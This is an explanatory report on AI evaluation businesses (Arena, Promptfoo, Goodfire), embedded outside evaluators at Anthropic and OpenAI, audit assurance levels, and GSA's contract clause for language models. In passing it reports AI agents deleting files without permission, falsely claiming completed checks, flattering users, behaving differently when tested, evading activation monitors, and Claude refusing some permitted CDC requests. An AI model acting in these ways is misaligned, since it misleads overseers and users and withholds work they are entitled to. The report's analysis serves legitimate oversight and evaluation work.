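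The headline of TechCrunch's interview with the founders, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, points to an obvious conflict of interest. Arena does protect against bias by hiding from voters which model wrote which answer and by publishing the code that computes the ranking. But the code doesn't show how many unreleased models a developer tried first, or how much data the developer received.

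*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, made both complaints. Cohere had a stake in the matter because Arena ranks its models. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could keep disappointing scores private. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with open weights had received less than a third combined.

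Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If a developer enters 27 equally good versions and each gets about 1,000 votes, the highest score will on average be about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of contests, but in a crowded field it can move a model up several places.

Arena disputed some of the figures and said that any developer could submit models for testing before release. It also said that the versions differ in quality, so a developer who picks the best one is not just picking the luckiest. This is a fair point, and new votes after the release gradually reduce the effect of luck, but only if the developer releases the version it tested. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which took second place, and then released a different one, which came 32nd. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena changed its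 own rules.

Access to Arena's votes also helps a model rank higher. In October 2026, Arena described how it had trained image models on 5 million of its votes and moved one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in its own ranking. People may well prefer the new images for good reasons. But if customers can buy feedback from the voters who will later rank their models, part of a high score may come from fitting those voters' tastes.

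Arena also enters its own product, Max, in its Agent Arena and advertises the results. Max sends each request to whichever model is likely to handle it best. Outsiders can't easily check whether Arena treats Max the same as the other entrants.

### Is a preference ranking a safety product?

Contrary Research, which writes for investors, files Arena under "AI Evaluation & Safety". The original ranking doesn't really fit that category, because people vote for answers they like, which can be wrong or flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training. A bank customer might likewise prefer an agent that confidently promises a refund over one that correctly refuses it.

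Arena's newer rankings come much closer. In July 2026 it added one that takes factual accuracy into account, tacitly admitting that votes alone don't measure it. The Alignment Index followed in October and compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with agents. It checks whether they take actions the user didn't ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they haven't done. Arena found that newer generations did better, but even the best models still sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never made.

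These are the failures that would worry the bank, and a good result on other tests doesn't rule them out. Claude Fable came ninth in the preliminary index, according to IT之家. In November a newer version, Fable 5.2, led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points. Because the results are for different versions, they show only that a buyer should look up both results.

The index also has an advantage over a fixed test, because sessions with real users are harder for models to recognise as tests. When it announced the October round, Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models notice they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check models in actual use. But the index's sessions come from Arena's users rather than a bank's customers, and it rates general agents, not the one the vendor has built. Arena has not said how much of its revenue, if any, comes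 from the index.

### What it means to read a model's internal features

Promptfoo and Arena test a model's outputs, while Goodfire examines its internal workings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The activations contain the results of the model's computation so far, but not in a readable form. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so nobody can label one "overdraft" or "invented fact".

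Researchers have had more success with patterns across many numbers. These patterns are called features, and each can be pictured as a direction in the space of all possible activations. To find features, researchers often train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. Because it can use only a few at a time, it tends to learn patterns that correspond to recognisable things. The researchers then name each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

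A toy example with three numbers shows how reading and altering work. Suppose the activations at one point are x = (0.2, 1.5, −0.3), and the direction d = (0, 0.8, 0.6) stands for "the model is making this up". Multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results gives the strength of the feature:

x · d = 0.2 × 0 + 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.02

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever this value exceeds 0.9. To remove the feature, the software subtracts 1.02 × d, which leaves (0.2, 0.684, −0.912). This reduces the feature's strength to zero, and the model continues its computation from the altered numbers. Adding a multiple of d would strengthen the feature instead. Real models have thousands of numbers at each point, and the hard part is establishing that d stands for invention rather than, say, unusual names.

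A monitor that reads a model's activations can need only a little extra arithmetic, unlike a separate guardrail, because the model computes the activations anyway. But the bank's vendor couldn't install such a monitor in a model that it can use only through the developer's service.

### What Goodfire sells and how well it works

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, from April 2025, lists Anthropic among the investors and describes a platform called Ember. Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire on the deal, said Ember gives customers direct access to what happens inside a model. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

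In its announcement of that round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire says it works "deeply and selectively" with its partners, which include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. Customers seem to be buying joint research projects more than finished software. Goodfire's clearest everyday product is a monitor, built with the Japanese internet company Rakuten, that detects personal information in users' messages. Goodfire hasn't published its revenue. In November 2026 it became one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

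Some of Goodfire's work aims to learn biology from models rather than to prevent them from doing harm. Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. It found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from studying the inner workings of such a model. Such a finding would be valuable to a drug company.

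Goodfire's best evidence on safety is that it halved hallucinations, or invented answers, in a language model. It used interpretability to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This reduction would matter a lot to the bank. But to judge the method, a buyer would need to know how well the same effort would have worked if spent on ordinary training or on looking up facts, and whether hallucinations fell simply because the model answered fewer questions.

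Using internal signals for training is also risky. If training rewards a model whenever the "making this up" signal is weak, the model may learn to invent facts without producing the signal. The monitor would then show an improvement that hadn't happened. Checking the answers against known facts guards against this, so the internal method still needs ordinary tests.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that monitors built on sparse autoencoders, the most popular interpretability technique, did worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The team moved researchers to other work. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, found that asking for a concept in the prompt steered a model towards it better than any of the methods it tested that altered activations.

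These two results don't show that interpretability as a whole fails. The simple classifier that did best in DeepMind's comparison also reads internal activations, and a company could sell it too. Steering by prompt doesn't help against an attacker who can also write prompts. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones. Goodfire has since described how it collects activations from a trillion-parameter model, although collecting activations is much easier than understanding them.

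The strongest reason to expect demand for interpretability is that outside tests may become less reliable. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a perfect score on the vendor's 500 questions is weak evidence of how the agent will treat customers. Goodfire published research in June 2026 on detecting this from a model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next word. Interpretability would be much more valuable to buyers if such a method could show that an agent had passed its tests without recognising them.

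### Three businesses with different buyers

| | Promptfoo | Arena | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | Companies that build or use applications | Model developers | Companies that train or run their own models |
| What they pay for | Shared records, reports and guardrails | Votes and analysis | Joint projects and monitors |
| Does revenue recur? | Probably, since tests need repeating | Only while customers keep testing | Unclear, since projects end |
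| Does a public contract or rule name the product? | No known case | No known case | No known case |

Of the three, Promptfoo comes closest to selling something that companies must have before they launch an AI application. Webster and D'Angelo say that tests for security, safety and other risks were the biggest obstacle to launching these applications, especially at large companies. That suggests many companies require applications to pass an internal review. But each company sets its own requirements, can change them, and can meet them with a competitor's tool or its own scripts.

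Arena depends on a habit among developers, who cite its rankings when they launch models because customers and journalists look at them. A developer that stayed away would seem to be hiding something. This pressure is real, but it falls on a handful of companies and concerns popularity more than safety. Goodfire has the fewest potential buyers of the three, because most organisations that use AI neither train a model nor run one whose activations they can read.

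A contract that required testing wouldn't necessarily help Promptfoo, LMArena or Goodfire. If the bank required its vendor to answer 500 questions from the fee schedule correctly before every release and hand over the results, the vendor could comply using Promptfoo's free version. But a seller has to pay an outsider for a certificate. In May 2026 Goodfire announced that it had obtained a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers how it protects customers' data. Large companies were asking software suppliers for such reports long before companies sold interpretability products.

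## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators examine parts of their model training from inside the companies' offices and publish at least some of the findings. A bank that buys a customer-service agent built on one of these models can't see how the developer trained it, and neither can the agent's vendor.

External evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise a test. Apollo, which checks models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem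 behind July's intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo itself wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge at length. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

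### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and how dangerous they might be. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that METR publishes its own results and Anthropic has no veto. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

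METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

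METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepts Anthropic's view that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed the review to be published even though this finding was awkward for the company.

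### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying how models behave, and Goodfire is the interpretability company discussed earlier. The table lists each evaluator's assignment. It draws on OpenAI's descriptions of the work, which Mowshowitz quotes, and on two evaluators' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

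| Evaluator | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Its own findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
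| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards? | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal computations reveal during training? | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's platform | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

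OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and delays in publication. It had already asked for some time to fix problems before assessors publish them, in principles described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such delays are normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw early can help attackers.

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's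 evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report the outage. An employee who wanted to warn outsiders would have reason to doubt that telling Apollo would do much.

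The terms are still much better than those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing and treated the contract itself as confidential. Now Apollo says that OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and evaluators can describe the conditions they worked under. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see what the public can't.

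### The four AI Assurance Levels

Whether this work counts as an audit depends on how much the evaluators can verify for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Some of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so organisations that would carry out the audits helped design the scale.

Their audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit's level indicates how confident a reader can be in the result.

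At AAL-1, auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. At the upper levels, auditors take less and less for granted and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

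A hypothetical example, which is not part of the proposal, illustrates the difference. A developer claims to monitor all use of its models by its own staff.

| Level | How an auditor might check the claim |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the developer's description and test the monitor on examples |
| AAL-2 | Also interview staff, read incident records and choose which logs to inspect |
| AAL-3 | Trace activity across all the relevant systems without relying on the developer's selection |
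| AAL-4 | Establish that no unmonitored copy of a model is running on any of the developer's chips |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, defined as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. They call it the peak of current practice, so evaluators already know how to do it, though it is demanding for a company that has never given outsiders access. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon because tests of a single model miss too much. A model that is never sold can still cause harm inside the company, and good safeguards are of little use if managers ignore the warnings.

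The proposal describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and pilots to change that. Proving that something is absent, such as a hidden copy of a model, is much harder than testing a model the developer has handed over. An auditor would also need to inspect a developer's most valuable secrets without leaking them. The proposal suggests letting part of the audit team view documents on site, or having an AI summarise information too sensitive to share, though the second option would require the auditor to trust that AI.

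Even with better access, evaluators would have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because developers seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Financial auditors work from accounting rules that define a correct balance sheet, whereas an evaluator at Anthropic has to decide what to measure. Two competent teams could therefore reach different answers from the same evidence.

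### Where the autumn agreements fall on the scale

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. The evaluators have broad access, and they investigated a company-wide question, how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But the assessment covered only one area of risk, and an AAL-2 audit would also have to cover others, such as how well Anthropic protects its models from theft.

Apollo's project at OpenAI is somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It follows one danger through training, testing and internal use, which goes well beyond testing a finished model. However, Apollo has limited access to staff and needs OpenAI's confirmation, so it relies on the company's word more than an AAL-2 auditor should.

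METR's first assignment at OpenAI is probably a deep version of AAL-1, since it concerns a single training run, although METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce's pilot is also AAL-1, with selected tests and a handful of models. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, so it doesn't really belong on the scale. Mowshowitz thinks this work closely resembles contract work. It could make the models safer, perhaps more than any of the reports will, but it gives outsiders little assurance.

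Redactions alone don't lower an audit's level. Brundage and colleagues accept a shortened public report, provided that boards and sometimes regulators get the full one. They are stricter about outdated conclusions, which they want to lapse automatically when the underlying facts change. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and METR published its review of the July models almost four months after the date it assessed.

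### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient, and a client who dislikes one auditor can hire another. This problem may be worse in AI than in accounting because there are so few clients. Losing one client would take a fifth of the revenue of an AI auditor with five developers paying equal fees, but only a small share of a large accounting firm's.

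There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely reported compliance far less often, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may explain only part of the improvement.

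AI developers could pay into a similar pool, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Insurers or investors could also commission audits, though an insurer would care mostly about the losses it covers. Governments or donors could pay instead, but they can cut the budget for reasons unrelated to quality. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises auditors of listed companies in the United States.

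The case for letting developers pay their evaluators is mostly practical, since developers create the risk and have the money, and skilled evaluators are expensive. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or free use of its models, and that this never depends on the results, though some assessors decline it. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

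Refusing a fee removes only part of the conflict of interest, because the developer still controls access. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the original agreement allows. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer if it wants to return next year. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic two months later, which suggests that Gyges was too pessimistic about its willingness to criticise, but he is right that Anthropic controls METR's authority. A paid evaluator with guaranteed access and a firm right to publish would probably be more independent than an unpaid one whose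 access the company can end.

### Grants and venture capital

Most of the nonprofit evaluators rely on donors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. METR says AI companies have also given it access and tokens, the units used to measure model use. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and red teaming, has raised more than $30 million. Grants let evaluators publish findings that no customer would pay for, but getting them takes a lot of work. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reported that fundraising took up a lot of the organisation's leaders' time and that Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis.

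Venture capital comes in larger amounts. Goodfire's $150 million round in February 2026 would have paid for 30 of METR's lines of work for a year. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, raised $80 million in 2025. These investors expect sales to grow, and the customers who most need this work are the AI developers. Developers may also want to buy the evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire had accepted, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors would have become part of OpenAI, much as Promptfoo did in March.

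Some organisations have changed form as the work has grown. METR began as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. Arena grew from a university project into a company worth billions. Apollo now promotes a product called Watcher on its website alongside its research, so it may come to rely less on donors and more on customers.

### Access by permission

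Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with independent evaluators or decline to renew them, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Both companies also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but that pledge is loose enough that a short pilot could satisfy it.

Competition between developers has so far done more than any written rule to bring in independent evaluators. Altman's promise followed Amodei's, and a developer that admits no evaluators now has to explain why. More developers had already accepted a weaker form of outside scrutiny. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Competitive pressure can fade, particularly if one evaluator publishes something damaging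 and the developers that stayed out lose no business.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, so outside scrutiny would become a legal duty instead of depending on the developers' permission. Buyers could also require outside audits as a condition of sale. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to do so, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defence. No commercial buyer is known to have required a report by METR or Apollo before buying a model.

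The bank could be the first, by telling its vendor to use only models from developers that have passed at least an AAL-1 audit in the past year. At that level, though, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, so the bank would learn something about the audited system but little about how the developer is run.

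## The US government's contract clause for language models

The US government has more power over model developers than a single bank does, because it can write the same terms into the contracts of many agencies at once. In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, started putting clause 552.239-7001 into its contracts for language models. The clause mostly protects the government's data. It doesn't require vendors to hire a red team or install guardrails, and the first draft would have stopped them from enforcing some of their own safety limits.

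### From the March draft to the October text

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026. It was based on two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, on using and buying AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", so a seller of image-recognition software would have had to follow rules written largely for chatbots.

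After vendors objected, GSA published a revision on 17 June and asked for comments by 3 August. The revision, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), narrowed the clause to large language models (LLMs) that process government data.

GSA issued the final text around 1 October as a "class deviation", which lets it change its buying rules before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, although it took effect only on 19 October, and may also add it to existing contracts. The clause applies until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, and GSA has set no date for that.

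The table compares the three versions. The March column follows GSA's own text. The June column draws mainly on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* and a summary by the legal publisher PubK. The October column draws on Will and on the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
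| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM processes government data, except for incidental use and common products with an LLM built in | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Data protection | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; no training on them | Same ownership and training ban, with more protection for contractors' own material | Wider exemption for contractors' own material; new protection for records that reveal how the government works |
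| Disclosure of AI used | Every AI system used, within 30 days of award, and any changes made to satisfy foreign or commercial rules | Still includes changes made to satisfy other rules | Nothing for tools that stay inside the contractor's own systems; documentation on request for the rest |
| "American AI" | Foreign systems and components banned | Preference for LLMs from US-incorporated companies, with checks on foreign control | Checks remain, but contractors needn't pass them on to makers of fully open models or open-source components |
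| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and neutral | Stricter duty | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; most of the "unbiased AI" language gone |
| Incident reporting | Security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | Incidents within 72 hours | Material violations of the clause within 72 hours |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for its AI providers | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
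| Licence for "any lawful Government purpose" | Yes, with a ban on refusals under the vendor's own policies | Dropped | Not restored |

The original ban on foreign AI would have been very hard to obey. It covered any AI component developed by a non-US entity, so one small language-detection model from a French university could have disqualified an otherwise American product.

The June draft was narrower than the first but applied further down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its duties could extend to companies with no part in the main contract. The draft also tightened the "unbiased AI" duty, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

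### What vendors have to do now

If a federal benefits agency bought the same kind of agent as the bank to answer questions from the public, most of the vendor's new duties would concern the agency's data. Both drafts gave the government ownership of whatever its staff or the public typed in and whatever the model answered, and the October changes keep these rules but refine them. Cloud hosts and support companies, for instance, may see government data only as far as the contract requires.

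The October text also protects what GSA calls "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works. If an agency's questions about one company jumped from 10 a week to 4,000, an outsider who saw the logs could guess that an investigation was under way, even if no single question was sensitive. The vendor therefore can't treat such logs as its own business statistics.

A smaller set of duties governs how the model behaves. The vendor must use reasonable efforts to make the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. It must hand over documentation on request, including its methods for testing bias. It must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes its answers less truthful.

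The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends the contract because of the vendor's failures, the vendor must help pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

Little remains of the third kind of duty, which restricts a vendor's own safety limits. The clause still overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, but it no longer includes a licence for every lawful purpose, which would have conflicted with a vendor's ban on, say, surveillance. Will's account of the final duties doesn't include a ban on refusals either.

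The March draft, by contrast, barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though GSA added that vendors wouldn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Developers could therefore probably have kept refusals they had trained into a model, but vendors would have had to remove any separate guardrail that blocked requests under their own rules, or at least make it let the government's requests through. Companies that sell guardrails could have lost business from a very large customer.

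GSA had some reason to worry about refusals. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, while a member of the public may not. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, so solving it didn't require a general ban on refusals.

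#### Does the clause require testing?

None of the October duties that Will or Wiley describes requires a vendor to run safety evaluations, red-team its product or use a guardrail. The seven-day notice comes closest to requiring a guardrail, but it applies only when existing protection gets weaker, so a vendor that never had a guardrail has nothing to report.

The demand for testing methods may push vendors to test for bias, since an agency that asks for them will think less of a vendor that has none. It does less to address other risks. For example, the vendor of the benefits agent could comply without ever checking whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded PDF.

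The March draft was more explicit about testing. It required vendors to make commercial efforts towards "regular evaluation of system outputs" against verified facts. Systems that worked in several steps also had to summarise those steps and show their sources. The draft did not mention outside auditors, and a vendor could have met these requirements with its own staff and free software such as Promptfoo.

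The government's right to run its own tests could be stronger than any of this. Under the March draft, the government could keep its test questions secret, as the bank could with questions from its fee schedule. But GSA lets agencies test without requiring them to, and an agency without the staff or interest may never do so.

The clause meets the first of the four tests for a standard requirement, because it is written into contracts and names specific things that vendors must do. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Vendors that reject the clause would have to find another route to federal buyers, and some companies had warned over the summer that they might. GSA has made careful handling of data standard, but the clause does not yet require vendors to buy evaluations or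 guardrails.

### The vendors' objections and GSA's replies

More than 75 organisations and people commented on the June draft. Contractors had already called it an improvement on the first draft (Robles, 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*), and the contractors' group PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence. Most of the remaining complaints were about who should be responsible for a model that somebody else had made.

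Nvidia, which releases models that anyone can download, argued that the developers of such models often never see any government data. If an agency's contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may not know. The developer couldn't promise to protect the data, so the flow-down rules would exclude its model from federal contracts. Palantir, whose platform lets customers use other companies' models, would have been responsible for models it doesn't control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft was also worried about open and third-party models. All three companies had signed a letter in July, along with more than 200 others, asking the government to protect open-weight models.

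GSA accepted much of this argument. Flow-down now depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data, as Nvidia had proposed. But the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, and GSA raised the contractor's duty in vetting AI subcontractors from "due diligence" to "best efforts". Nvidia also got only part of what it wanted on the foreign-control rules. Contractors needn't pass these rules on to makers who publish their models' weights, code and training data, but there is no such exception for makers who publish only the weights. Most of the best-known downloadable models are released with weights only, so the lack of an exception matters, mainly for models from abroad.

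Basing obligations on who handles government data is sensible for protecting privacy, but it leaves a safety gap. A developer that never handles that data may know that its model is easy to hijack, and the October rules don't require it to tell anyone.

The second big complaint was about neutrality. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can't guarantee that someone else's model is neutral, or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content. The software industry group BSA wanted GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts and to use widely available tests instead of its own undisclosed ones. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app developers, asked for clearer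 terms and time to fix violations.

GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building partisan judgments into a model. It couldn't drop the idea entirely, because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow such principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", as Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries about the tests for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could call almost anything ideological.

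BSA's objection to undisclosed tests is harder to judge. Secrecy stops vendors from training a model to pass the test, but a vendor that fails a secret test of "ideological content" can't tell whether the model or the test is biased. GSA could solve this by publishing the method and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions secret.

GSA made the suspension terms less favorable to vendors. In June it proposed letting agencies suspend a model until the vendor fixed its problems. Now agencies can suspend a model at any time, without that condition. GSA also ignored Palantir's request to withdraw the rule. Palantir had argued partly that GSA lacks the authority to make rules for the whole government.

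### The Pentagon asks Anthropic for fewer restrictions

The March licence for "any lawful Government purpose" closely resembled a term that the Pentagon was demanding from AI vendors at the time. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. GSA's draft is dated February 2026, so GSA may well have been following the same policy, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

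Anthropic was the vendor that refused. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had met the Pentagon's demanding security requirements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that the department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work, and that it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

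The dispute was about two limits in the contract. Anthropic let its military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second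 that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

#### Each side's reasons

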